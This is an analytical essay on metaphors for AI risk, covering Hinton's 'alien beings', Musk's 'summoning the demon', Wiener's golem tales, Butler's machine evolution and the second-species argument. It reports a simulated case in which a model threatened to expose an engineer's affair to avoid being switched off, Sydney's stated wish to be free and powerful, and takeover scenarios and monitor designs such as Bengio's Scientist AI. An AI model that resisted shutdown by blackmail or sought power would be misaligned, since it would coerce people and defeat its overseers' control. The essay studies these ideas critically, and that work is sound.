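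The argument depends on how much time is left before the arrival and how long the preparations take. As an invented example, suppose that the arrival is equally likely to be 20 or 50 years away, and that preparing is equally likely to take 15 or 45 years, whichever arrival date is right. If people start now, they fail only if the arrival is early and the work is slow, a probability of one in four. If they wait ten years, they have 10 or 40 years left and succeed only if the arrival is late and the work is quick, so the probability of failure rises to three in four. Russell told TIME that the important thing is which happens first, the arrival of general-purpose AI or "figuring out how to make it safe".

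None of these numbers describes what the visitors want. The argument requires some chance that they will do harm, but it works equally well whether the harm comes from malice, indifference or clumsiness. It therefore can't show that any one of these is likely.

In 2010 Hawking advised people to avoid contact with real aliens, saying that a visit from them would go much as Columbus's landing in America went for the Native Americans. "We only have to look at ourselves", he said, to see how intelligent life might develop into something we wouldn't want to meet. Preposterous Universe's *Hawking* (2010) largely agreed. Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, compared this warning with Hawking's later one about AI and observed that together they could imply that people should neither search for advanced civilisations nor try to build superior machines.

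The reasoning behind Hawking's 2010 warning is harder to apply to machines. He guessed at the motives of aliens from human history, which may be reasonable for creatures that also evolved by competing with one another. Bostrom accepted this for aliens but argued that an AI might be stranger still. A machine did not evolve this way, though it may have been trained on many accounts of conquerors such as Columbus.

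### Hinton's aliens

In the 2014 comparison the aliens were still decades away, but by May 2023 Hinton was saying that they had landed. Lazarus (*The godfather of AI*, 2023) met him ten minutes after the New York Times announced that he was leaving Google, and Hinton said he had been unable to sleep for months. Sara Brown, writing for MIT's business school, reports that Hinton left partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about the relationship between humans and digital intelligence.

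Hinton's talks have since taken titles from the remark. The session with Thompson in July 2025 was called "Are we creating alien beings?", although only the host uses the word "alien" in the transcript on dig.watch. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), in a summary dated January 2026, records that he called a lecture at Queen's University in Canada "Living with Alien Beings". He used the same title for a talk at MIT's computer science laboratory, and returned to "Are we creating alien beings?" for his MIT lecture in May 2026.

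People who create a being have choices that people who receive a visitor lack, and Hinton does not always distinguish between the two situations. Keen On's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'* summarises an interview in which he argued that people should be as concerned as if they had spotted an alien invasion fleet through a telescope. The aliens in the 2014 comparison said only that they would arrive. An invasion fleet has a purpose, and Hinton needs a separate reason for attributing one to AI.

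Much of what Hinton says under these titles is about how *similar* AI systems are to people. At Queen's he responded to the complaint that language models differ from us because they make things up. He cited the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who compared John Dean's testimony about the Watergate scandal with recordings of the meetings Dean had described. Dean had reported meetings that never happened and attributed remarks to the wrong people, though he was trying to tell the truth. Hinton thinks human memory and language models both get details wrong because they rebuild a plausible account from the strengths of many connections.

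Hinton also argues that AI and human experience are alike. In his example, a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm points at an object correctly until somebody puts a prism in front of the lens. Once it learns about the prism, it says that the object is really straight ahead but that it had the subjective experience that the object was off to one side. Hinton claims that it would then be using the words "subjective experience" just as people do. The abstract of his talk in MIT CSAIL's *Living with Alien Beings* dismisses as "crazy" the idea that language models are "stochastic parrots", which string words together without understanding them. These arguments, if sound, support calling the systems beings but not calling them alien. Hinton bases the second claim mainly on a fact about how digital machines learn.

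### How identical copies pool what they learn

Suppose that a developer makes 10,000 copies of a network, all with the same adjustable numbers, or weights, which we can call w. Each copy reads a different part of the data. For each copy the training program works out a gradient g, a list showing which way, and how strongly, to move every weight in order to reduce that copy's errors. It then averages the lists and changes all the copies in the same way:

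new w = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₀₀₀₀) ÷ 10,000

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The copies are still identical afterwards, and each has adjusted to data that the other 9,999 read. This works because each weight plays the same part in every copy. No two brains have the same wiring, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head. Hinton asked his audience at Queen's to imagine a thousand students who each take a different course and share their weights as they go. After a few years, every student would know the content of all thousand courses.

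Copies of a network with a trillion weights can exchange trillions of bits every time they average their weights. People have to use language, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits. At that rate, conveying a trillion bits would take ten billion sentences, and someone who spoke one every five seconds without stopping would need almost 1,600 years to say them all.

That comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage. A gradient depends only on the text a copy has just read and on weights that every copy already has, so it cannot carry more new information than the text contained, however many numbers the program sends. Pooling also works only between copies of the same network. Two companies with different networks can't average their weights, although one model can learn from another's answers. Hinton points out that even this conveys more than speech does, because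 a model gives a probability for each of about 32,000 possible next pieces of text. If it rates "garbage truck" a more likely mistake for "BMW" than "carrot", a model trained on its answers learns something about all three. Companies also normally keep a model's weights fixed while it talks to customers, so the copies that millions of people use don't learn from one another during those conversations.

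Even with these qualifications, AI systems do differ from us in their inner workings. This difference helps explain how one system can know far more than any person, and gives a reason to expect that gap to grow, but we can't infer from it what the system will do with the knowledge. In the July session Hinton said that digital intelligences might simply be better than ours, that they would realise this, and that they "may not need us" except perhaps to keep the power stations running. But a being that doesn't need people might still like them, or ignore them. To conclude that such systems are dangerous, Hinton relies on his argument that AI systems will seek power as a sub-goal, which would apply just as well to a single machine that never shared anything.

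### Blackmail and the tiger cub

When Thompson asked Hinton what worried him most about current language models, Hinton said that one had decided to blackmail the engineer who was going to turn it off. According to the summary of the Queen's lecture, this happened in a simulated company, where the model discovered that it might be replaced and thought of threatening to reveal the engineer's affair. Hinton told Thompson that nobody had trained the model to do this. He said it had learned to by "absorbing a lot of text from the internet", and had worked out that blackmail was a good way to avoid being turned off.

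This explanation does not fit well with the title of the session. If the model got the idea from human writing, it was doing something people do, for reasons people would recognise. The idea depends on knowing that people hide their affairs and will give up a good deal to keep them hidden, which one would not expect an alien to know on arrival. Hinton had given a similar explanation at an MIT conference two days after his remark about the aliens who speak good English, saying that these systems "will have learned from us" how to manipulate people, by reading every novel and everything Machiavelli wrote (Fortune, 2023).

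Hinton gave Thompson another reason for the blackmail: the model had goals and knew it could not achieve them if it was turned off. This is Bostrom's instrumental reasoning, and it is compatible with the point about text. The model might try to avoid being turned off because staying on helps it achieve its goals, and it might have learned from people how to do that. A mind can work very differently from ours and still use our methods, so Hinton is not contradicting himself. But neither part of his explanation depends on the model being alien.

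Researchers could try to measure how much each part contributes. An AI that faces replacement and discovers an engineer's guilty secret is close to the plot of a thriller, and a system trained to continue text might blackmail the engineer because that is what happens next in such stories. If so, it should resort to blackmail less often when the same threat comes in a mundane setting unlikely to appear in fiction. If it still protects itself there, and in ways that have no precedent in fiction, the explanation from useful sub-goals would look stronger.

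Hinton's favourite comparison in the session was between AI and a tiger cub. He said that someone who owns a cute cub had better worry about what happens when it grows up, and that this cub "can already blackmail you". Thompson asked whether the tiger had a 20% chance of eating its owner in the next 20 years, and Hinton agreed, having warned that such numbers are "just gut feelings". In the Keen On interview he gave 10–20%, and said he meant that nobody has a clue. At Queen's he added that a lion might spare its owner out of attachment, since lions are social, but that a tiger would not.

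The tiger comparison fits poorly with the alien one, because people know what tiger cubs become from watching many of them grow up, and they have no such knowledge of aliens or AI. The contrast with lions also implies that AI will be a loner, which Hinton's own account of the training makes doubtful. Unlike tigers, AI learns by reading what people say to each other. That doesn't guarantee affection, but it does mean we can learn very little about AI from the solitary habits of tigers.

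### Mothers and children

Hinton's remedy is for superintelligent AI to care for people as a mother cares for her baby. He thinks it is a fantasy that people will stay in charge of a superintelligent assistant the way a ship's captain is in charge of his officers. He knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother. The baby has control, he says, because evolution made mothers unable to bear the sound of their babies crying. Fortune (2025) quoted him in August as saying of superintelligent AIs, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." By December he was recommending "maternal instincts" for AI in an interview with GZERO Media (2025).

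The comparison does give him an answer to the hard question of why a machine that could rewrite its own goals would keep the goal of caring. He argues that most mothers would not choose to stop caring when their baby cries, even if they could. He also expects the caring AIs to keep the dangerous ones under control, because he thinks people won't be able to.

Hinton himself says that the proposal to give AI a maternal instinct is "not very good". Evolution produced maternal care because parents who neglected their young left fewer descendants, and nothing comparable yet rewards an AI for looking after people. A baby's control over its mother is also limited. It gets fed, but it doesn't decide where the family lives, so people in that position might be safe without being free. It is unclear, too, how anyone would give an AI this instinct. Developers would have to put it in deliberately, which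 relies on what Bostrom calls design competence, or the model would have to pick it up from human writing. Neither would be possible with a visitor from space, so the remedy only makes sense if AI differs from an alien in the most important respect, that people can influence its motives.

By the middle of 2026 Hinton had reversed the roles, making people the parents. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, reports a conversation in New York in which Hinton compared training an AI with bringing up a child. Asked about the choice of training text, he said, "Would you teach your child to read on the diaries of serial killers?" He also criticised companies for competing to make the smartest AI when nobody was putting much effort into making one that cares about us. His advice about training text assumes that a model comes to resemble what it is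 trained on, and if so, one can begin to predict a model's behaviour by looking at that text.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of language models, replied that researchers are creating not beings but "interactive fiction", trained to predict the language of actual beings, and that Hinton should know better. Lichtenberg takes this as an argument about consciousness, and much of what Hinton says about experience depends on who is right. Hinton's warning about blackmail doesn't, because a threat from a fictional character can do real damage if the program that writes the character can send email. The word "alien" also fits Marcus's description less well than Hinton's, since a fiction made by predicting human language would be a very human product.

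### Alien decisions

The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses the word "alien" in a narrower sense. In his book *Nexus* (2024) he suggests reading the letters AI as "alien intelligence". He means that it makes decisions and forms ideas in ways that are foreign to us, not that it comes from space. One of his examples is a move by AlphaGo, a program that Google's DeepMind built to play the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol, in March 2016, looked like a mistake to expert commentators, but AlphaGo went on to win.

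By calling AI alien, Harari claims much less than he would by comparing it to an invasion fleet. The word describes how a system works and how its choices look to us, but leaves open what goals the system has. People knew that AlphaGo's goal was to win, so they could bet on it, as they could on Kasparov. Harari is more worried about decisions outside games, such as those about money and law, where people may have to live with choices they can't understand. A bank that lets a program decide on loans has no final score to check its decisions against. If the program rejects a customer for reasons nobody understands, the customer can't tell whether it found something people missed or made a mistake.

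## Musk's demon and the claim that control fails

Musk's comparison of AI to a demon is partly an unflattering comment on the people who develop AI, because somebody has to summon a demon, whereas an alien fleet would come uninvited.

Musk made the demon remark on 24 October 2014, at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department, where he talked mostly about rockets, Mars and cars. SpacePolicyOnline's *Elon Musk* mentioned it only in a closing list of "other topics", and MIT News' *AeroAstro turns 100* left it out.

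The fullest transcript is in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*. An audience member asked Musk whether he planned to enter the field of AI and whether it was close to being ready for use. He answered neither question. In about a hundred words, he said that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that he was increasingly inclined to want regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, to make sure "we don't do something very foolish". He then compared AI research to summoning a demon. In the stories, he said, a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it "doesn't work out".

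The questioner joked that this meant no HAL 9000 would be going to Mars. Musk replied that HAL, the computer that murders astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what he had in mind. He was still thinking about AI when the next question came, and Fox News reported that he asked the speaker to repeat it.

The transcripts differ on one important point. In Electrek's *Elon Musk* (2014), Musk says that "increasingly scientists think" there should be oversight. In the Daily Dot and Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), whose reporter was at the event, he gives this only as his own view. Musk gave no reason why the man with the pentagram must fail, and relied on stories he expected his audience to know.

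### Servants that obey and spirits that hate

Half a century earlier, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had compared automation to sorcery in *God and Golem, Inc.* The book drew on lectures from 1962 and came out just after his death in 1964, according to Crichton's review, *Norbert Wiener On Man and His Machine*. Wiener called the machine the modern counterpart of the golem of Prague. The Wilson Quarterly's *Ignorance and Bliss* retells the best-known version of that legend, in which the sixteenth-century rabbi Judah Löw brings a clay figure to life by putting a slip of paper with God's name in its mouth. The golem obeys him, and every Friday evening he takes the slip out for the Sabbath. One Friday he forgets, and in the usual ending the golem runs wild until he removes the slip.

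Wiener retold three other tales at more length. In the *Thousand Nights and a Night*, a fisherman opens a sealed jar and frees a jinni, a spirit that King Solomon had imprisoned. The jinni had once meant to reward whoever released it, but after waiting for ages it has decided to kill him. The fisherman saves himself by flattering it into going back into the jar to show how so great a being could fit. In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a lazy boy enchants a broom to fetch water and can't remember the words that stop it. He nearly drowns before his master comes home.

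The third tale is W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw". A couple with a talisman that grants wishes ask it for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then visits to tell them that the son has died in an accident, and offers them £200 in sympathy. They wish their son back, hear knocking in the night, and use their last wish to send away whatever is at the door.

Wiener took all of these to show that magic is "singularly literal-minded" and grants what people ask for, not what they intend. He expected learning machines to be the same. If a general tells a machine to win a war game but doesn't define victory to include his own side's survival, the machine may win by sacrificing everyone on his side.

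That moral fits the broom, but not the jinni, which obeys no orders and wants the fisherman dead. People can make a literal servant safer by wording their orders better or by keeping a way to stop it. Better wording doesn't protect them from an enemy, which will look for gaps in it.

Literal-mindedness explains less of the monkey's paw story than Wiener allowed. A family could receive £200 in many ways, few of which involve a death, so magic that was merely literal would seldom grant the wish this way. In Jacobs's story, the holy man who enchanted the paw wanted to prove the folly of defying fate. The harm was possible because the paw took the wish literally, but it happened because of ill will. A machine without ill will would need some other reason to choose a harmful method. Wiener's war machine has one, because sacrificing its own side may help it to win.

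Musk himself had given a similar example two weeks before his MIT talk. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) reports that Musk imagined a program for getting rid of junk email that can repeatedly improve itself and concludes that the best way to get rid of spam is to get rid of people. Unlike a demon, this program hates nobody and is doing the job that people gave it.

Some invented figures show why a spam filter might kill everyone to stop spam. Suppose that spammers send ten billion messages a day and the filter stops 99.99% of them. A million still get through, but none would if everyone were dead. A program that counts only spam therefore ranks killing everyone higher, even though the filter works almost perfectly. Now suppose that the programmer also counts each death as equal to one spam message. Killing eight billion people would then score far worse than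 letting through a day's million messages. But over a century 36.5 billion messages would get through, so killing everyone would score better. Whether this filter is safe depends on how far into the future it counts, which its programmer may never have thought about.

### Does an AI resemble the demon?

In the stories, the demon has its own purposes before anyone summons it. Someone summons it deliberately, hoping to gain something, and trusts rules that fail to control it. The listener knows that the demon will escape, but not how, and blames the summoner for his confidence. An AI could resemble the demon in some of these ways and not in others.

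The comparison is weakest on the demon's purposes, because a summoned demon already has its own, while any aims an AI has come from how people build and train it. An AI also doesn't have to be hostile. Yudkowsky had argued for years that it could be dangerous without hating people, because it might have another use for the atoms they are made of. Vice's *Elon Musk*, reporting on the MIT talk, took Musk to mean much the same, and cited Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who called this "extinction by side-effect". If Yudkowsky and Dewey are right, the image of a demon could make people less safe by leading them to watch for malice and relax when a system is polite.

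Less than three weeks after Musk's talk, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told readers to "relax" in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014). He argued that machines had no purposes to worry about. The Roomba was perhaps the robot with the most intention in the world, he wrote, but it did not know that people existed and treated them as obstacles. When dirt rattled in its suction system, it circled until the rattling died down, without understanding that it was cleaning somebody's house. Brooks wrote that an AI that meant harm would need intentions, a deep enough understanding of people to outwit them, and hands or other tools better than ours. He thought all this would most likely take centuries, and called the worry about evil AI "pure fear mongering".

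His argument was against malevolent AI, so it doesn't refute the spam filter example, which involves no malice, but it does raise a problem for it. A machine as ignorant as a Roomba can't plan to remove humanity, because it doesn't know that humans exist. A machine that follows instructions literally would have to understand the world very well to be dangerous, and if it understood people well enough to defeat them, it would surely understand that a request for less spam was not a request for their deaths.

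Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for a servant that understands what its master meant and kills anyway. That servant is more complicated than Wiener's broom, because its fault lies in the aim it got from training and not in how it read the request. Wiener also assumed that computers would have to reject vague ideas as formless, but language models handle vague requests well. If literal-mindedness is still a problem, it has moved from the request to the training, where a program rewards the model according to a score that may leave out something its designers care about.

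Brooks's timetable looks less plausible now than when he wrote. He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, which found that experts had done no better than amateurs and that people tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were writing. Brooks reasonably concluded that nobody knows, but that undermines his own guess of centuries as much as anybody else's guess of decades. In *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, a LessWrong thread, one commenter agreed with most of what he said but would not rule out a breakthrough within 25 years. A little over a decade after Brooks wrote, the model in the simulation Hinton described threatened to reveal an engineer's affair, which showed some knowledge of people that a Roomba lacks.

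Musk's central claim is that control fails, and folklore is poor evidence for it because people rarely tell stories about magicians who keep their demons under control. Even in the stories they do tell, control is often kept or regained: the fisherman gets the jinni back into its jar, the sorcerer comes home in time, and the rabbi stills his golem every Friday but one. Musk also cannot have believed that control always fails, unless all he wanted from regulators was to stop people from building AI.

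Wiener gave a better reason for pessimism. Engineers can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding when it breaks down, but only because they know that pumps can explode. He wrote that such a safeguard is of very little value against a danger nobody has recognised. A pentagram has the same weakness, because it holds the demon only if the man who draws it has thought of everything the demon might try, and he probably hasn't if the demon is more intelligent than he is.

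The risk of failure grows with each attempt to contain a system. If each attempt has a 1% chance of failing, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This supports "control will fail sooner or later" rather than "control fails". How bad that is depends on whether people can recover from a failure, as the fisherman did. Wiener thought that they usually can if they compare the results with what they wanted as they go, and that the danger grows when nobody can inspect a machine until it has finished. He wrote that he would have hated to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over if it headed for a tree.

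The listener can foresee trouble without knowing how the demon will get out, because wanting to harm people is part of what the word "demon" means. By using the image, Musk therefore attributes this goal to AI without any evidence, and a listener who accepts it will easily accept the rest of the forecast.

### Summoners who are not confident

Edelstein, in *Elon Musk warns MIT students against 'summoning the demon' of AI*, interpreted Musk as warning that researchers would wrongly think they could control what they made. Wiener had instead blamed the "gadget worshiper," who admires the machine because it never talks back and because he can hand it responsibility for decisions he would rather not answer for.

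In March 2023, the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein (2023) applied the word "summoning" to the people building language models in *This Changes Everything*. He wrote that "the coders casting these spells have no idea what will stumble through the portal" and that they admitted this freely. He did not blame overconfidence or laziness. He cited a 2022 survey that asked AI experts how likely it was that people would fail to control future systems, causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10%. Klein wrote that the coders "believe they might summon demons" and "are calling anyway".

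If that is accurate, the moral of Musk's story does not apply to them. Warning a man that his pentagram may not hold is useless if he already thinks there is one chance in ten that it won't. When Klein asked these developers why they did the work, many eventually told him that they felt a responsibility to bring a new form of intelligence into the world. He also described a race in which any company that slows down expects another to speed up. Neither motive depends on confidence that the technology can be controlled, so Klein called for society as a whole either to adapt much faster or to make a collective, enforceable decision to slow the technology down.

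Klein's summoner also knows less than Musk's. A magician in the old stories calls a particular demon, often by name, but the developers in Klein's column do not know what they are calling. The image now suggests only that the thing may be evil, not that it will be. When Karpathy later spoke of "summoning ghosts", the word "summoning" carried little threat.

When an audience member at the MIT talk asked whether Musk planned to enter the field of AI, he had already invested in it. Live Science reported that he, Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher had put $40 million into Vicarious, a company that planned to build an artificial brain, and that he had told CNBC he wanted to keep an eye on the field. He helped found OpenAI at the end of 2015, left its board in 2018, and in 2023 started xAI, which makes the Grok models. His involvement doesn't refute his warning, since someone who expects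 others to build dangerous AI anyway may want to be the one trying to control it. But the man in his story presumably also thought he could control the demon.

Journalists kept quoting Musk's 2014 remark about the demon. Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems* excerpts an article in which the reporter recalls it alongside a comment by Ryan Calo, who works on robotics policy at the University of Washington. Calo found it interesting to hear Musk talk about AI killing people when somebody had died in a self-driving car that Musk built. The press's repeated return to the 2014 remark suggests that Musk never made a habit of the image, though it does not show that he gave it up.

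### People who mean it literally

Klein took the word "summoning" from his colleague Ross Douthat. Douthat believes that angels and demons exist, according to *Ezra Klein interviews Ross Douthat on his Christian religious beliefs* (2025), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True.

The novelist Paul Kingsnorth, an Orthodox Christian, raised the literal reading in a 2023 essay for The Free Press, asking "What if it's not a metaphor?" Klein had used the word "usher" of the developers, and Kingsnorth asked who they were ushering in. He found one possible answer in Rudolf Steiner, an Austrian occultist who lectured in 1919 on the coming of Ahriman, a cold and calculating spirit of matter. In 1986 the computer scientist David Black suggested that computers would be the body in which Ahriman arrived. Kingsnorth rejects Steiner's theology but thinks that something is arriving and that the internet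 is its nervous system.

Kingsnorth's evidence includes a 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot. Roose asked what it would do if it had no rules. It answered that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive, and added an emoji of a purple face with devil's horns. Kingsnorth thought this read like some being struggling to be born. But Sydney, like the model in Hinton's blackmail example, may have been following a familiar plot, since Roose's question invited it to play an imprisoned spirit and the horns are a human convention. If so, a language model could learn to act like a demon from the same stories Musk had in mind.

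A literal demon's aims would be easier to predict than an AI's. RealClearReligion's *AI and the Forces of Darkness* (2024) quotes Kingsnorth as saying that demons always seek to take people away from God, and that they will appear through technology because it is the best way to get our attention. He bases this on Christian doctrine, not on studying the machines, so nothing researchers discover about a network is likely to change his mind. It is also hard to think of an observation that would distinguish his view from the view that companies design their products to hold people's attention, since we would expect the same distracted users either way.

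Someone who blames the companies can ask for regulation, as Musk did, whereas Kingsnorth recommends *ascesis*, the Christian practice of self-denial. He has given up smartphones and turns off his computer at weekends. He admits that if the spirits are real, such moderation will not be enough, and some people may have to take a hammer to their phones.

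## AI as a new species

Less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter arguing that machines were evolving too and would one day rule the earth. The English writer Samuel Butler (1863) wrote it under the name Cellarius. Butler had got Darwin's book soon after he arrived in the colony, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, and had already published a dialogue in which one speaker defends the theory and another attacks it.

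Butler said he knew too little to sort machines into genera and species, but he sketched how somebody might. He traced the watch back to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and suggested that clocks may go extinct like the dinosaurs, leaving only the watch. He also noted that some machines have small useless parts inherited from an ancestor. He replaced natural selection with "subservience to the use of man", since people keep and improve the machines that serve them. This is closer to dog breeding than to evolution in the wild, and it still describes fairly well how companies decide which AI models to keep.

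Butler wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected the machines to be free of jealousy, avarice and ambition, and people to become to them what horses and dogs are to us. He also expected them to treat people well, because they would need people to fuel them, mend them and make more of them. His description of their character is just human nature without the vices. His argument from their needs is better because it applies whatever the machines are like, but it holds only while they can't reproduce without us. Butler thought they might eventually learn to do so, since people would help them.

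Butler predicted that people would live comfortably as the machines' pets, then called for "war to the death" against every machine. He argued that if people objected that this was impossible, that proved they were already slaves. That doesn't follow, because a town can depend on its waterworks without being enslaved by them. It is hard to tell how much of the letter is a joke, since Butler also regretted that nobody could yet breed two steam engines together. He expanded the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and denied reviewers' claims that those chapters were meant to make Darwin look absurd.

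The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar forecast in earnest in *Mind Children* (1988), with more enthusiasm than alarm. He expected machines to equal people within forty years. Leithauser, reviewing the book in *No Loyalty to DNA*, understood him to be proposing that living things be divided first into an organic and an inorganic empire, a deeper division than the one between plants and animals.

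Moravec thought of the machines as our children because they would inherit our culture, though not our genes. Culture would pass "directly from generation to generation of ever more capable intelligent machinery", as Moravec put it, and would no longer depend on human bodies, which lose most of what they learn when they die. Language models, which learn from human writing, fit this description better than any robot of 1988. The word "children" also encourages people to expect affection and a family likeness, but human children get these partly from genes and years of care, which machines lack.

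### Musk, Page and the word "speciesist"

Someone who thinks of AI as humanity's offspring may not mind much if it takes over. Musk says that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had this attitude. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* gives the fullest account of Musk's testimony about Page, from his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026. Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page answered that this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Courthouse News defines the word as someone who prefers humans to digital life-forms. Musk testified that OpenAI exists because of that insult.

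Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls this an "oft-told story", and Business Today's *Larry Page once wanted Elon Musk to inherit his billions* reports that a version of it appears in Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. The story still rests on Musk's word, and he and Page fell out when Musk hired one of Google's best researchers for OpenAI. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, has given it some indirect support. Semana's *Elon Musk reaccionó a una predicción de Larry Page* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he recalled a 2015 lunch at Musk's company SpaceX. Suleyman said that Page questioned his attitude to other forms of intelligence and told him that by the end of the century Page would be exploring the galaxies at the head of a von Neumann probe, a hypothetical spacecraft that builds copies of itself from materials it finds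 on the way. This makes Musk's account of Page's sympathies more believable, but it doesn't confirm that Page would have accepted human extinction.

In the 1970s the philosopher Peter Singer popularized the word "speciesism" for the habit of discounting an animal's suffering merely because the animal isn't human. His argument starts from the fact that animals can suffer, so the charge against Musk holds only if an AI can suffer or want something. If it can, Singer's principle would forbid ignoring its suffering, but it would hardly make the death of every human acceptable.

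### The second species argument

Russell's version of the worry, which he calls the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible*, does not depend on whether machines can suffer. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas now live where people leave them enough forest, and they have no say in it. Russell asks whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, called the same reasoning the "second species argument" in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). If the machines don't want to obey, he wrote, humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth.

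1. Humans control the fate of other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. People may build machines that are much more intelligent than people.
3. Intelligence would give those machines the kind of power over us that it gave us over gorillas.
4. So the fate of humanity may come to depend on what the machines do.

The first premise leaves out much of what makes people powerful. Humans have had brains about as large as ours for some 300,000 years, but they began to farm only about 12,000 years ago. Most of what changed in between was what people knew and how many of them worked together. One could therefore argue that culture gave humans their power over gorillas, and that a very clever machine on its own would be no more formidable than a very clever castaway. But this offers little comfort, because a language model starts with a large share of human culture and its copies can pool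 what they learn, as Hinton points out. A stronger objection seems to be that human control over other species is patchy. People have eradicated smallpox but have failed to get rid of rats after centuries of trying.

A sceptic can challenge the second premise by pointing to a long record of premature forecasts. Moravec (1998) looked back on his own with some amusement. He first asked somebody to spend billions of dollars on computers that might produce a single humanlike machine. Later he promised human competence from multimillion-dollar computers in twenty years, and in 1988 he "rescheduled" it for ten-thousand-dollar personal computers in forty years, which would be 2028. But the premise is only that people *may* build such machines, so a record of wrong dates does little to refute it. People's ability to choose does matter, because companies decide every year how capable a system to train,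 whereas the gorillas' ancestors never decided to produce humans.

The third premise is the weakest. People harm gorillas by clearing forest and hunting because they want land and meat. A machine that answered questions brilliantly but had no goals of its own would have no such motive. Ngo's full argument addresses this by adding that the machines will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that those goals will conflict with ours, and that such machines would end up in control. The history of gorillas is not evidence for the first two claims, because humans got their desires from evolution and machines would have to get theirs from another source. Developers can also test AI systems and choose among them, whereas gorillas had no such control over human evolution.

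Even if all the premises are true, they show only that humans would depend on AI, not that it would destroy them. There are now more than a thousand mountain gorillas, many more than in the 1980s, because people decided to protect them. But the gorillas still don't control their future, which is what Russell means by a loss of "autonomy". Butler's well-kept human pets would have suffered the same loss.

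### Hinton's passing phase and Bengio's competitor

In his best-known remark on this subject, made at an MIT conference in May 2023, Hinton said it was quite conceivable that humanity is "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". He reasoned that digital intelligence could not have evolved by itself, because it needs a great deal of energy and very careful manufacture, so biological intelligence had to come first and build it. The remark doesn't use the word "species". It describes intelligence as evolving, with humans as one of its stages, much as Moravec did.

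The word "evolution" can make the replacement of humans by AI sound more inevitable than it is. New kinds of life often arise without replacing older ones. Animals did not replace bacteria, for example, and fish still exist. Hinton therefore needs a reason why a more intelligent newcomer would replace humans, and he relies on his argument about power as a sub-goal.

In a podcast interview in June 2025, he suggested that anyone who wants to know what life is like for creatures that are not the most intelligent should ask a chicken. The example is a good reply to Butler, because being needed may be enough to keep a species going without giving its members good lives. People depend on chickens for food and have made them one of the most common birds on Earth, but few would say that people treat them kindly.

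Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2025 that it would be dangerous to build machines that were much smarter than us and had their own preservation goals. He said this would be "like creating a competitor to humanity that is smarter than us". On this view, a highly intelligent machine becomes a competitor only if it also has such goals, so a developer might avoid the rivalry by leaving them out.

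Bengio has proposed a way of doing so. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes a system called Scientist AI, and the same year he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. One part of the system produces theories that would explain the available data, and the other answers questions by working out how probable each answer is given those theories. Its builders would train it to explain the world, not to please anybody or get anything done. It would have no goals of its own, and it should admit uncertainty where several theories fit the facts equally well.

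The Scientist AI is also meant to serve as a guard on AI systems that do act. Before another system carries out a step, a program would ask the Scientist AI how likely the step is to cause serious harm, and block the step if the probability is above some limit, say one in a thousand. The Scientist AI doesn't need to want people to be safe to do this, as long as its estimates are accurate.

Bengio's proposal has some obvious difficulties. Anyone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most likely achieve some aim and carrying out each answer. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to sell machines that do things. And a guard can only block harms that it predicts, a problem Wiener had already noticed with safeguards in general. Still, Bengio identifies the part of the design that would make a machine a rival and tries to remove it, which the gorilla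 comparison can't do.

### Suleyman's digital species

Suleyman has used the word "species" more than either of them, and has changed his mind about what the word is for. In an April 2024 TED talk (Suleyman, 2024), he described his six-year-old nephew chatting to Pi, an AI his previous company had made. The boy asked what an AI was. Suleyman said it was a clever piece of software that had read most of the text on the open internet and could talk about anything. The boy replied, "So like a person then?"

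Suleyman told the audience that AI is best understood as "something like a new digital species", and that this was the "most fundamentally honest way" to describe what was coming. He warned them not to take it too literally. AI systems speak our languages, have memory and personality, make simple plans and can act on their own if people let them. He rejected the word "tool" because tools are entirely subject to human control. People who thought of AI as a species would be more likely to ask what limits it needed.

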